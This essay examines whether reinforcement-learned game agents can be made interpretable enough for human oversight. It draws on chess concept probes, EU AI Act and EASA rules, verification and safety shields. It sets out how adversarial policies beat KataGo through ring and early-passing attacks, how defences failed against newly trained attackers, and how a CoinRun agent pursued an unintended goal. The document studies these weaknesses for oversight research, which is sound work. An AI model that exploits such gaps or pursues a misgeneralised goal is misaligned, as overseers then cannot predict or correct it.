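# Can reinforcement-learned game agents be made interpretable enough for human oversight of autonomous control?

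## What does it mean to oversee a controller that has taught itself?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. The method has produced chess programs stronger than any human player, and engineers increasingly use it for control problems such as steering vehicles. The resulting agents are usually neural networks. Their designers can measure how well they perform without knowing what they have learned, which becomes a practical problem when someone has to answer for their behaviour. One line of research tries to explain these agents through concepts, meaning properties of a situation that people can name and verify, such as "the king is in check".

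### A chess agent that plays itself

Chess is a convenient example because its rules are familiar and human experts have written extensively about how to play it. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained two agents on smaller boards, one 4×5 and one 6×6, so that research groups with modest computers could repeat the work.

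At each turn, a reinforcement-learned agent faces a state, which in chess is the board position and whose turn it is. It chooses an action, here a legal move. The rules of the game and the opponent's reply then produce a new state and a reward. A common scheme gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or for any move that does not end the game. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard notation, in which a deterministic policy π assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy gives every action a probability, π(a|s).

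An agent that considered only its next reward would play chess badly, because nearly every move earns 0. It therefore needs a value estimate. The state-value V^π(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows policy π (designers often make later rewards count for a little less). If the policy wins 60 per cent of its games from some position, draws 30 per cent and loses 10 per cent, the value of that position is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.5. The action-value Q^π(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it plays move a in state s and then follows π, so it can be used to compare moves.

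Before each move, the agent also runs a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, concentrating on the branches the network rates as promising. The search usually finds a better move than the network would choose on its own, so the network can be trained further to match the search's results.

Hammersborg and Strümke gave their networks random weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the first games were close to random play. Early on, the agents learned mostly by stumbling into checkmates, after which the training procedure strengthened whatever had led to them. The smaller agent played 25,000 games against itself (100 rounds of 250), and the larger played 200,000 (400 rounds of 500). AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered full-sized chess in the same way, played an estimated 44 million. The smallest board allows a search of the whole game, and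 Hammersborg and Strümke found that perfect play leads to a draw. Their agent drew almost all its simulated games, so we can be fairly sure that it plays well, but we can't tell from those draws what it has learned about chess.

### Why there is nothing to read

The designers of a self-taught chess agent specify the rules of the game, the shape of the network and the reward, but not that queens are valuable or that an exposed king is a liability. Much of reinforcement learning's appeal is that it needs only a goal, since for many control problems nobody can list the right decision for every situation. The drawback is that no document sets out what the agent knows.

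A simple hand-written cruise control might contain the line "if the gap to the car ahead is under two seconds, brake". An engineer who wonders what the car will do at a gap of one and a half seconds can find that line and change the threshold if it is wrong. Older chess programs similarly contained a value for the queen, about nine pawns, that a reader could look up in the code.

A policy network receives the board as an array of numbers and passes them through successive layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and outputs a number, its activation, to the next layer. Anyone with access to the network can print every weight and activation, but none of them is labelled. If the agent distinguishes positions in which its king is in check, the distinction may lie in a pattern across many units, each of which also contributes to other things. Hammersborg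 and Strümke recover some information from their own networks with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from the activations, so their claim that humans cannot interpret deep neural networks at all seems too strong. They looked for four concepts: being in check, having more material than the opponent, being able to capture the opponent's queen, and having a checkmate available. A person can verify each of these by looking at the board, but cannot verify a claim about an individual unit that way.

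*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which proposes a method for building safety cases for learned components, points out that standard reinforcement learning maximises expected return and does not inherently consider whether the decisions along the way are safe. This hardly matters in chess, where a win through a risky position counts the same as a quiet one, but it matters a good deal for a vehicle. Designers can add constraints or costs to the training, an approach known as safe reinforcement learning, but only for hazards they have thought of.

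### Three tasks for an overseer

From here on, human oversight means a person's ability to approve, monitor, stop or correct a system on the basis of adequate knowledge. These are different jobs, and an explanation that helps with one may be useless for another.

Before a policy goes into service, someone has to decide whether to approve it, usually based on test results. Tests record what the policy did in the situations the testers chose. For example, a chess agent could overlook attacks along one diagonal when its king is in a particular corner and still win nearly all its test games, as might an agent without the fault. To help with approval, an explanation has to let a person tell which agent has the fault when their scores are similar.

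Monitoring takes place while the system runs. The overseer has to notice that the policy is about to fail early enough to stop it, so an explanation should let a person predict the agent's next action, or at least recognise the kind of situation in which that action will be bad. Unlike approval, monitoring is done under time pressure. A chess player may have minutes to study an explanation, while the supervisor of a car has perhaps a second. The agent's own value estimate can serve as a crude alarm, since a sudden drop means that the network now predicts a worse outcome. But if the network is wrong about a position, its value estimate may well be wrong too, and then the alarm will not go off when the overseer needs it.

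Correction follows a failure. With the cruise control above, it meant finding and editing a line of code. With a learned policy, the cause might be a kind of situation missing from training, a badly chosen reward, or a distinction the network never learned to represent, and each needs a different repair. An explanation that supports correction must therefore let a person locate what to change. Engineers can always retrain without knowing the cause, but they will find it hard to tell whether the new policy has lost the fault or merely passes the test that exposed it.

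Hammersborg and Strümke hold that investigating what an agent has learned is crucial for oversight, though one could disagree. Either way, an explanation should be judged by whether people who have it perform oversight tasks better than people who do not. Whether they like the explanation or trust the agent more after reading it is a separate matter. An explanation can do its job by lowering trust. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) notes in its guidance on machine learning that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not raise the user's trust in the system.

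### What the EU's AI Act requires

Rule-makers have arrived at a similar list. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that covers certain listed uses and certain safety-related products. A chess program does not belong to it, but some learned controllers will. Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and the provider (broadly, the company that develops it) must supply it in such a form that the overseers can do five things:

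- understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something equivalent.

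Most of what Article 14 requires is monitoring. The requirement to understand a system's capacities and limitations also bears on approval, but little in the article concerns finding the cause of a fault and repairing it. It also doesn't oblige anyone to explain a network's inner workings. The five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. A provider could plausibly argue that a clear display, good training and a reliable stop button are enough for a given product. Anyone who believes that overseers must know which concepts a policy has learned will have to argue for it on grounds other than the Act's wording.

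Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically, or more than it deserves. A supervisor who has watched a learned agent make ten thousand sensible moves will probably not examine the next one carefully, and a policy that rarely fails gives its supervisor very little practice in catching failures. The AI Act's remedy is to require awareness of the bias. This seems inadequate, because an overseer can know all about automation bias and still be unable to tell which of the agent's moves deserves a second look. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the provision, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce.

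As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed it along with the other requirements for high-risk systems, citing among other reasons the late arrival of technical standards. The regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

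The AI Act reaches machinery and aircraft indirectly, through the rules for each sector. The Commission must add requirements that reflect the Act's to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In aviation, those who draft the detailed rules on AI safety components must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14. The provisions that connect the Act to aviation law have applied since 27 July 2026, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. These provisions bind rule-makers, so they will affect airlines and aircraft builders only through the rules that follow.

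The amended Act also ties the definition of a safety component more closely to the provider's intent. A system meant solely for performance optimisation, automation or convenience does not fulfil a safety function, even inside a regulated product. How a company describes its learned controller may therefore partly determine whether Article 14 applies to it.

### What the aviation regulator asks for

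EASA has gone into much more detail in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is guidance for companies that expect to seek approval, though EASA warns that it is not yet definitive. The paper defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, with a suitable level of detail and at a suitable time.

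The right kind of explanation depends on who needs it. EASA distinguishes developers, certification authorities and accident investigators from the people who work with the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. The first group wants to establish how inputs cause outputs, find the model's limits, and identify regions of its input space where it performs badly. The second group wants help anticipating the system's behaviour and understanding its decisions. For this group, EASA expects designers to balance the detail of an explanation against the mental effort of understanding it. Approval, monitoring and correction all fit into this scheme, but they involve different readers with different amounts of time.

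Nine objectives turn the technical side into something an applicant can show:

| Objectives | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 and EXP-02 | Identify who besides the end user needs explanations, and what they need them for |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs |
| EXP-04 | Have the system indicate how confident it is in its output |
| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits |
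| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Record the monitoring results and the data needed to explain behaviour afterwards |

The needs under EXP-02 should at least include finding leftover bias and showing the absence of unintended behaviour, which is close to what approval requires. Yet only EXP-03 concerns methods of explanation themselves, and the examples EASA gives there, such as heat maps of the image regions that influenced an output, come from computer vision and are described as illustrative. The monitoring objectives are more concrete and require less insight into the network, since a system can check that its inputs lie within the range it was designed for without anyone knowing what the network does with them. EASA regards explainability as impractical until other methods have established confidence that the system works as intended, and does not offer explanation as a substitute for evidence of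 performance.

The 2024 paper also leaves controllers trained by reinforcement learning, as the chess agent was, to a later issue. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act, but these cover only supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning again to follow, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a third issue of the concept paper for comment, which covers reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed that issue as a proposal. EASA also remarked in that paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Where there is no human in the loop, no person monitors the controller, so oversight has to rely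 more on approval and correction.

### Explaining one move or the whole policy

EASA's guidance distinguishes explanations of a single output from explanations of the model itself. Research on reinforcement learning makes much the same distinction between local explanations, which account for one choice of action, and global explanations, which describe the policy as a whole. Saulières adds an intermediate type, which explains a particular sequence of interactions between the agent and its environment.

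When a chess agent gives up a rook, a local explanation might be that the sacrifice opens a line to the enemy king, and that the agent would have kept the rook if the king had been one square further away. An explanation that identifies what would have to be different for the action to change is called counterfactual. A global explanation might be that the agent gives up material whenever it has a mating attack and otherwise keeps it. Researchers can reach a global account by training a policy that is readable from the start, such as a set of rules, by fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the opaque one, or by summarising the policy through a selection of telling situations. A readable policy also yields local explanations, since one can follow its rules for the position at hand. But a local explanation of the rook sacrifice tells us little about what the agent will do in other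 situations, such as an endgame.

Monitoring mostly requires local explanations, because the overseer has to deal with the next action, while approval requires global ones. Correction tends to need both, because investigators start from the move that went wrong and then have to find out how far the fault extends. Collecting local explanations is a poor way to get a global one. Explanations of a thousand good moves can all be correct even if the agent misses threats to its king along one diagonal, as long as the king never went into the corner where this matters.

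## Why would an overseer need to know what the agent has learned?

A chess agent can win nearly all its test games and still overlook attacks on its king from one direction. Hammersborg and Strümke believe that overseers must look for such gaps by investigating what the agent has learned and whether it agrees with what human experts know. They make the case in a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

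1. Tests reach only a small fraction of the situations an agent may face.
2. In all other situations, the agent's behaviour depends on what its network has learned.
3. Good test scores do not reveal what the network has learned.
4. Comparing the agent's concepts with expert knowledge does reveal it.
5. Overseers have to know how the agent will behave in untested situations, so they need that comparison.

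Few people would dispute that testing has limits. Hammersborg and Strümke cite an estimate that working out the value of the opening position in full-sized chess would mean evaluating about 10^123 positions, though their smallest board is an exception to these limits. An agent's behaviour in untested states depends on its network almost by definition, because the network turns states into actions, although a tree search can change the outcome.

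The game of Go provides unusually good evidence on whether good scores can hide what an agent has learned. The argument is weakest on another empirical question, whether concept comparisons can reveal what scores miss. An agent's dangerous gaps may not correspond to any concept that experts would think to check. The agent may also have an expected concept but use it differently. Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledge this about their own agents, which represent an advantage in material but may not treat it as a sign of who will win, as a human player would. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that overseers have no other way to get what they need.

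### What the data processing inequality supports

Hammersborg and Strümke lead into their argument with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let S be the true state of the world, X what the agent receives as input, and Z anything the network computes from X. Then

I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X),

where I(S; X), the mutual information, measures how much X reduces uncertainty about S. In other words, processing an input can preserve or lose information about the world but cannot add any. If a lorry hides a cyclist from a car's camera, and nothing in the image depends on whether the cyclist is there, no network can extract the answer from that image. An overseer therefore has good reason to check whether the inputs contain what the task requires.

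Hammersborg and Strümke also infer that explanation methods should detect what knowledge an agent has formed into concepts. That may be a sensible goal, but it doesn't follow from the inequality, which only sets an upper limit. A network that discarded its entire input would satisfy it too. The inequality also has no bearing on whether a network organises information in human terms. In chess, the position already determines whether the king is in check, so the input contains that information in full. A network that represents check in a later layer makes this information easier to read, but mutual information doesn't measure ease of reading.

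For the same reason, we can infer little about skill from the theorem. A chess position and the rules together determine who would win with perfect play, but working that out is difficult. A trained network's weights also carry information from past games about which kinds of position tended to lead to a win. The inequality limits how much information the network can extract about the current state, but an overseer mostly wants to know how the network uses that information.

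### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

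KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing itself, much as AlphaZero did. Its strength depends partly on how much it searches before each move, measured in visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move plays much better than the best humans. They then tried to beat it with an adversarial policy, an agent trained to make one particular opponent fail.

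Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could get the network's output for any position but had no access to the weights. The attacker began with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full program, so the researchers started it against an early version of KataGo and moved to stronger versions as it improved.

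The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. After Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing when passing could still change the result, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games against the unpatched version at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

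Yet the attacker plays Go badly. It ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public server, and a member of the research team who was new to Go beat it. It soon falls far behind KataGo, but it leaves a small, apparently lost group on the board, and KataGo's stones gradually form a ring around that group. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it. The researchers analysed one game in detail and thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have found the moves to save the ring.

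KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of such a game, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. A supervisor who relied on a drop in this estimate as a warning would usually have no time left to act. A person can also exploit the flaw unaided. A strong Go player on the research team studied the attacker's games, then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start.

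This is strong evidence that good results can hide a serious weakness. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw. KataGo's self-play produced too few large rings for the program to learn to judge them, although Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that an agent can become more robust by collecting its own experience.

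The evidence is less direct for a controller that has no opponent. The attacker wins at Go by deliberately creating rings, which are rare in normal play, but most vehicles don't face someone who has spent months searching for the situation they handle worst. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Still, a large fleet will meet rare situations by chance, and we can't infer from good average performance how it will handle them.

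### Defences fail against new attackers

According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attackers' project website, KataGo's creator David Wu began training the program against the ring attack in December 2022, starting about 0.1 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. After some months, KataGo could reliably beat the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

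*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced the program's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If KataGo misjudged rings because its network processed the board too locally, the transformer should have coped better.

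| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% |
| The same program | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

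Where a program has several rows, each row is for a different attacker. None of the defences withstood an attacker trained against it, and some of these attackers took little computation to train. The one that won 81 per cent of its games used less than 5 per cent of its opponent's training computation. The 91 per cent result came from an attack that involved no ring. In that attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture.

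Most of the other attackers found new versions of the ring that were larger, smaller, or had a different group inside. People find these versions about equally difficult, but a defender trained on one often failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily. That would be the kind of missing concept that worries Hammersborg and Strümke, although the evidence here is the pattern of losses.

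The defences did make attacks harder. In the nine-round series, each defender learned to beat the previous attacker in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which in their experiment took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

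A network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks has done better against the original attacker. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) played 720 games from openings that already contained a ring. The attacker succeeded in 23.91 per cent of them, compared with 70.44 per cent against a purely convolutional network. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their design, and new attackers defeated the earlier defences. They also trained both networks on human games rather than through self-play, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely source of the weakness.

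KataGo's self-play began switching to transformer networks in August 2026, according to its training website. The announcements describe these networks as stronger and more efficient but include no results against newly trained attackers. Given what happened to the earlier vision transformer, it would be unwise to assume that the change has removed the flaw.

### Learning the wrong goal

KataGo misjudges certain positions while playing for the result its designers wanted. A reinforcement-learned agent can also learn to competently pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. In the video game CoinRun, an agent must get past obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles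 well, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's skills carry over to new situations but the goal it was meant to pursue does not. On the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end required the same behaviour and earned the same reward. More tests on similar levels would have made the overseer more confident without showing which goal the agent had learned. An agent playing Pong can take a similar shortcut by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

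CoinRun supports the claim that scores can mislead, perhaps more clearly than Go, because an agent could score perfectly on the training levels while pursuing the wrong goal. However, Langosco and colleagues exposed the problem by changing the level and watching the agent. They had to suspect that it might have confused the coin with the end of the level, but did not need to find either concept in its network. Finding them might not have settled the question, since an agent can represent a coin without using that information to decide where to run.

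### Would comparing concepts have found the flaws?

Wang and colleagues did not know about the ring weakness until they had trained their attacker, but Wu had already seen it in other programs. Wu, writing as lightvector in the forum discussion *Ars Technica article about go*, reported testing other independently trained Go programs a couple of years earlier and finding that they too had great trouble with groups that loop back on themselves. Go players call one such situation the two-headed dragon. According to Wu, the new development was a program that automatically played for these positions.

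Expert knowledge was therefore useful well before the attack, for choosing which positions to test. Someone who knew about two-headed dragons could set one up and check whether the program evaluated it correctly. This partly supports comparing an agent with human experts, but the comparison covered the program's judgements, not its internal concepts, and did not show how reliably an opponent could exploit the error.

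Wu plausibly suggests that the network may judge whether a group is safe by, in effect, following its stones in every direction and counting eyes and liberties until it reaches the ends. A large ring has no ends, so the count goes round repeatedly, includes the same eyes or liberties several times, and makes the group look much safer than it is. Wu thinks such a method would work on more than 99.9 per cent of the data from natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better one.

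If Wu is right, a comparison of concepts could easily have missed the flaw. In a test of whether KataGo has the concept of a safe group, using positions from ordinary games, the results would have matched an expert's judgements almost every time. A researcher who deliberately included large rings could have found the disagreement, but so could one who simply checked KataGo's predicted result for those positions. Hammersborg and Strümke recognise that suitable examples may be hard to produce, and say that simulated ones should represent what the agent will encounter in its real environment. Before the attack, however, a representative sample of Go positions would have contained hardly any large rings.

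Wang and colleagues have since looked inside the networks by comparing positions before and after moving or recolouring a stone or two, which broke the ring without materially changing who was winning. The activations differed strongly in a few channels (each a set of units covering the whole board) in the 26th layer. Training KataGo against the ring attack changed the same channels. Researchers could start looking for the cause there, but Wang and colleagues caution that these channels may merely be affected by an error that arises earlier.

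Another study, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, examined how the program Leela Zero judges ladders, long chases in which one side repeatedly threatens to capture a fleeing group. It found that a single channel matters overwhelmingly for these judgements, but left open what mechanism is behind the ring attack. In a comment on the study, KataGo's developer suggested that researchers would learn more from studying how networks count eyes than how they count liberties. A network that counts too many eyes should judge a group safe whatever surrounds it, so the error would be easier to isolate. The evidence for miscounting comes from the networks' outputs, and the double-counting explanation remains a hypothesis.

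Testing for a concept did expose a deficiency in another case, that of ladders. Ju and colleagues froze their networks and trained a small additional component to predict from each one whether a group in a ladder would escape. It was right 59.15 per cent of the time with the convolutional network and 80.01 per cent with the mixed one. Half the groups escaped, but the researchers counted uncertain answers as wrong, so guessing would not necessarily have scored 50 per cent. The concept was evidently harder to recover from the convolutional network. But the researchers ran the test because Go programmers already knew that such programs struggle with ladders.

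The best evidence for examining an agent's internal workings comes from chess. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied the policy network of Leela, an open-source chess program, by converting the activations at each layer into a choice of move. In some puzzles, intermediate layers found the correct move but the network's final output was different. The researchers recovered the correct move in most of these cases by adjusting the activations to counteract concepts related to safety. An overseer who saw only the final move could tell that the program had failed the puzzle, but not that the network had already solved it. Knowing this helps an overseer decide how to correct the agent, because more training in calculation would make little sense for a network that finds the right move but does not output it. It helps less in deciding whether to approve an agent, since the researchers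 needed puzzles with known solutions to recognise the failures.

Even if concept comparisons reliably found hidden weaknesses, oversight would require them only if no other method worked. Wang and colleagues stopped the passing attack with a rule outside the network, without working out why the network passed. They later described a vulnerability that the rule introduced, and they could write the rule only because they had already seen KataGo fail. Engineers can use formal verification and shields that block unsafe actions to impose limits before a failure occurs, provided that someone can state in advance what the controller must not do.

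## Can a controller be overseen without being understood?

Engineers could oversee a learned policy without understanding its network. They would put limits around it that do not depend on what it has learned, and arrange for a person or another controller to take over when necessary. A lift's safety brake is a similar safeguard. It grips the guide rails when the car descends too fast, whatever has gone wrong in the motor or the control software, and an inspector can test it without knowing how either works.

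A policy can cause harm only through its actions, so a check on those actions can stop a harmful one whether it results from a missing concept or a wrong goal. The check can be much simpler than the policy, which makes it easier to test. It can also stay in place when engineers retrain the policy, whereas an explanation of the policy may no longer be accurate. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes keeping safety separate from performance as an advantage of such a check. In *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, company founder Or (2026) argues that the final authority over a robot's actions should include constraints that lie outside the model and that people can inspect.

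### Proving a property for a range of inputs

Formal verification can establish that a network behaves correctly for every input in a defined set. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot that steers by lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. Its network gives a score to each of three actions, y₀ for forward, y₁ for left and y₂ for right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. When an obstacle is directly ahead, it must not choose forward. Because the sensor is noisy, the engineers define a set X of all readings within a small distance of the expected one, and try to prove that

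max(y₁, y₂) > y₀ for every reading in X.

A verifier can cover all of these readings at once, while a test can only sample them. One approach is to turn the network and the forbidden outcome into logical constraints and search for a reading that satisfies both. Any such reading is a counterexample, and if a complete search finds none, then none of the readings leads to the forbidden outcome. In the worst case, however, the search time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

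The other approach passes ranges of numbers through the network's layers. Suppose the calculation shows that the forward score stays between 0.1 and 0.4 and the left score between 0.5 and 0.9. Forward can then never have the highest score, which completes the proof. If the range for forward reached 0.6, the result would be inconclusive, because the calculated ranges are usually wider than the scores the network can produce. The verifier would then split X into smaller sets and repeat the calculation for each one.

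The proof gives a certainty that no explanation of a network's concepts offers, but it covers only a single decision. As Marzari and colleagues note, a policy can pass such a check at every step and still end up in an unsafe state, because small errors add up over a long run. To verify whole runs, engineers also have to model how the environment responds to each action, and the calculation gets much harder the further ahead it goes. The policies in the survey's comparison of tools are small networks for tasks such as balancing a pole, landing a simulated spacecraft and avoiding collisions between aircraft. Verifying transformers, or policies that remember earlier observations, is still an open problem.

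Engineers also have to choose which set of inputs a proof covers and which property it proves. A proof about KataGo's play in ordinary positions would not have covered the large rings of stones that defeated it.

Some newer methods search a set of inputs for every one that leads to an unsafe action, giving engineers a map of where the policy fails. On one aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one covered 90.8 per cent of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. Marzari and colleagues suggest using such maps to decide where to collect more training data or block the policy's actions.

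### A shield around a drone

A shield blocks actions that could break a written safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) described one shield that removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses, and another that replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Both need a model of the environment but no information about how the policy works.

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the method with a drone that flies over a grid. In a simplified version of their example, columns are numbered from west to east and rows are lettered from south to north. The drone must avoid buildings in cells 5A and 5B. It can fly north or east, but a southwesterly wind may push it northeast instead.

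The computation works backwards from the crashes. It starts by marking 5A and 5B, then marks any cell where, given the wind, every action could take the drone into a marked cell. Cell 4A qualifies because flying north could end in 5B and flying east would end in 5A or 5B. The computation repeats this step until it finds no more such cells. The shield then blocks every action that could lead to a marked cell. In 3A, for example, it blocks flying east, even though the nearest building is two cells away, because the drone might end up in 4A, where no action is safe.

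Now suppose that someone has put up a crane in 5C, and nobody has added it to the model.

| Cell and action | Where the drone may end up | Model without the crane | Model with the crane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A, north | 3B or 4B | Safe | Unsafe |
| 3A, east | 4A or 4B | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 4A, north | 4B or 5B | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 4A, east | 5A or 5B | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 4B, north | 4C or 5C | Safe | Unsafe |
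| 4B, east | 5B or 5C | Unsafe | Unsafe |

With the old model, the shield lets the drone fly north from 3A. If the wind pushes the drone into 4B, the shield lets it fly north again, and another gust can carry it into the crane even though the shield has worked as designed. If the model had included the crane, the shield would have kept the drone out of 3A.

Ruling out every possible accident may leave a drone with nowhere to fly, so engineers often set a limit on risk instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

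risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of reaching each one, and r(s′) is the lowest probability of an accident that any policy could achieve from there. If the wind diverts the drone one time in ten and there is no crane, flying north from 4A has a risk of 0.1. Flying east from 3A leads to 4A nine times in ten, so its risk is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a shield with a limit of 0.1 allows it. But if the wind really diverts the drone three times in ten, the risk is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, more than twice the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) acknowledges this dependence, noting that the validity of the results depends only on the quality of the model.

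Even if the risk of each decision is limited, the risk of a whole mission can exceed that limit. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that faces four decisions in a row, each between a safe action and one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. A shield that ignores earlier choices could allow the risky action every time, and the total risk would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

Shields can still be very effective when the model is right. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross slippery ground beside lava, where the agent had a 10 per cent chance of slipping. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. With a shield set to a limit of 1 or 0.1 per cent, agents fell in only a few times and earned a high reward early on. The software generated the model for this game automatically from the game's definition,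 but Pranger and Könighofer call building faithful models in general a formidable challenge, and their tool can only handle environments with relatively few states. A shield must also match the agent's observations to a state in the model, which is easy on a grid but much harder with a camera in traffic.

If nobody knows the probabilities, the system can estimate them while the agent learns, as Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers must still know which transitions are possible, so this method would not reveal the crane. Early estimates are also imprecise. If the data show only that an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. But blocking uncertain actions can prevent the agent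 from collecting the data needed to narrow the estimates.

### Searching for the point where an action changes

Verification and shields both need a rule about what is unsafe. In *STACHE*, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) instead ask how much a situation can change before the policy acts differently. One of their examples is a simulated taxi on a 5×5 grid. Its state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination.

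The search starts from one state and looks up the policy's action there. It then tries every neighbouring state, where the taxi has moved one cell or the passenger's location or the destination is different. If the action stays the same, the search adds that state to a "robustness region" and tries its neighbours too. If the action changes, it records the state as a counterfactual and goes no further in that direction. The results are exact because the search queries the policy itself instead of a surrogate.

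When the taxi was at the passenger's location, the fully trained policy picked the passenger up, and the region contained three states. They differed in the destination, which doesn't matter for a pickup. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should. In another state, the policy drove south towards a passenger, and the region contained 125 of the 500 states. An untrained policy that tried to drive into a wall had a region of nine states, so a larger region doesn't necessarily mean a better decision.

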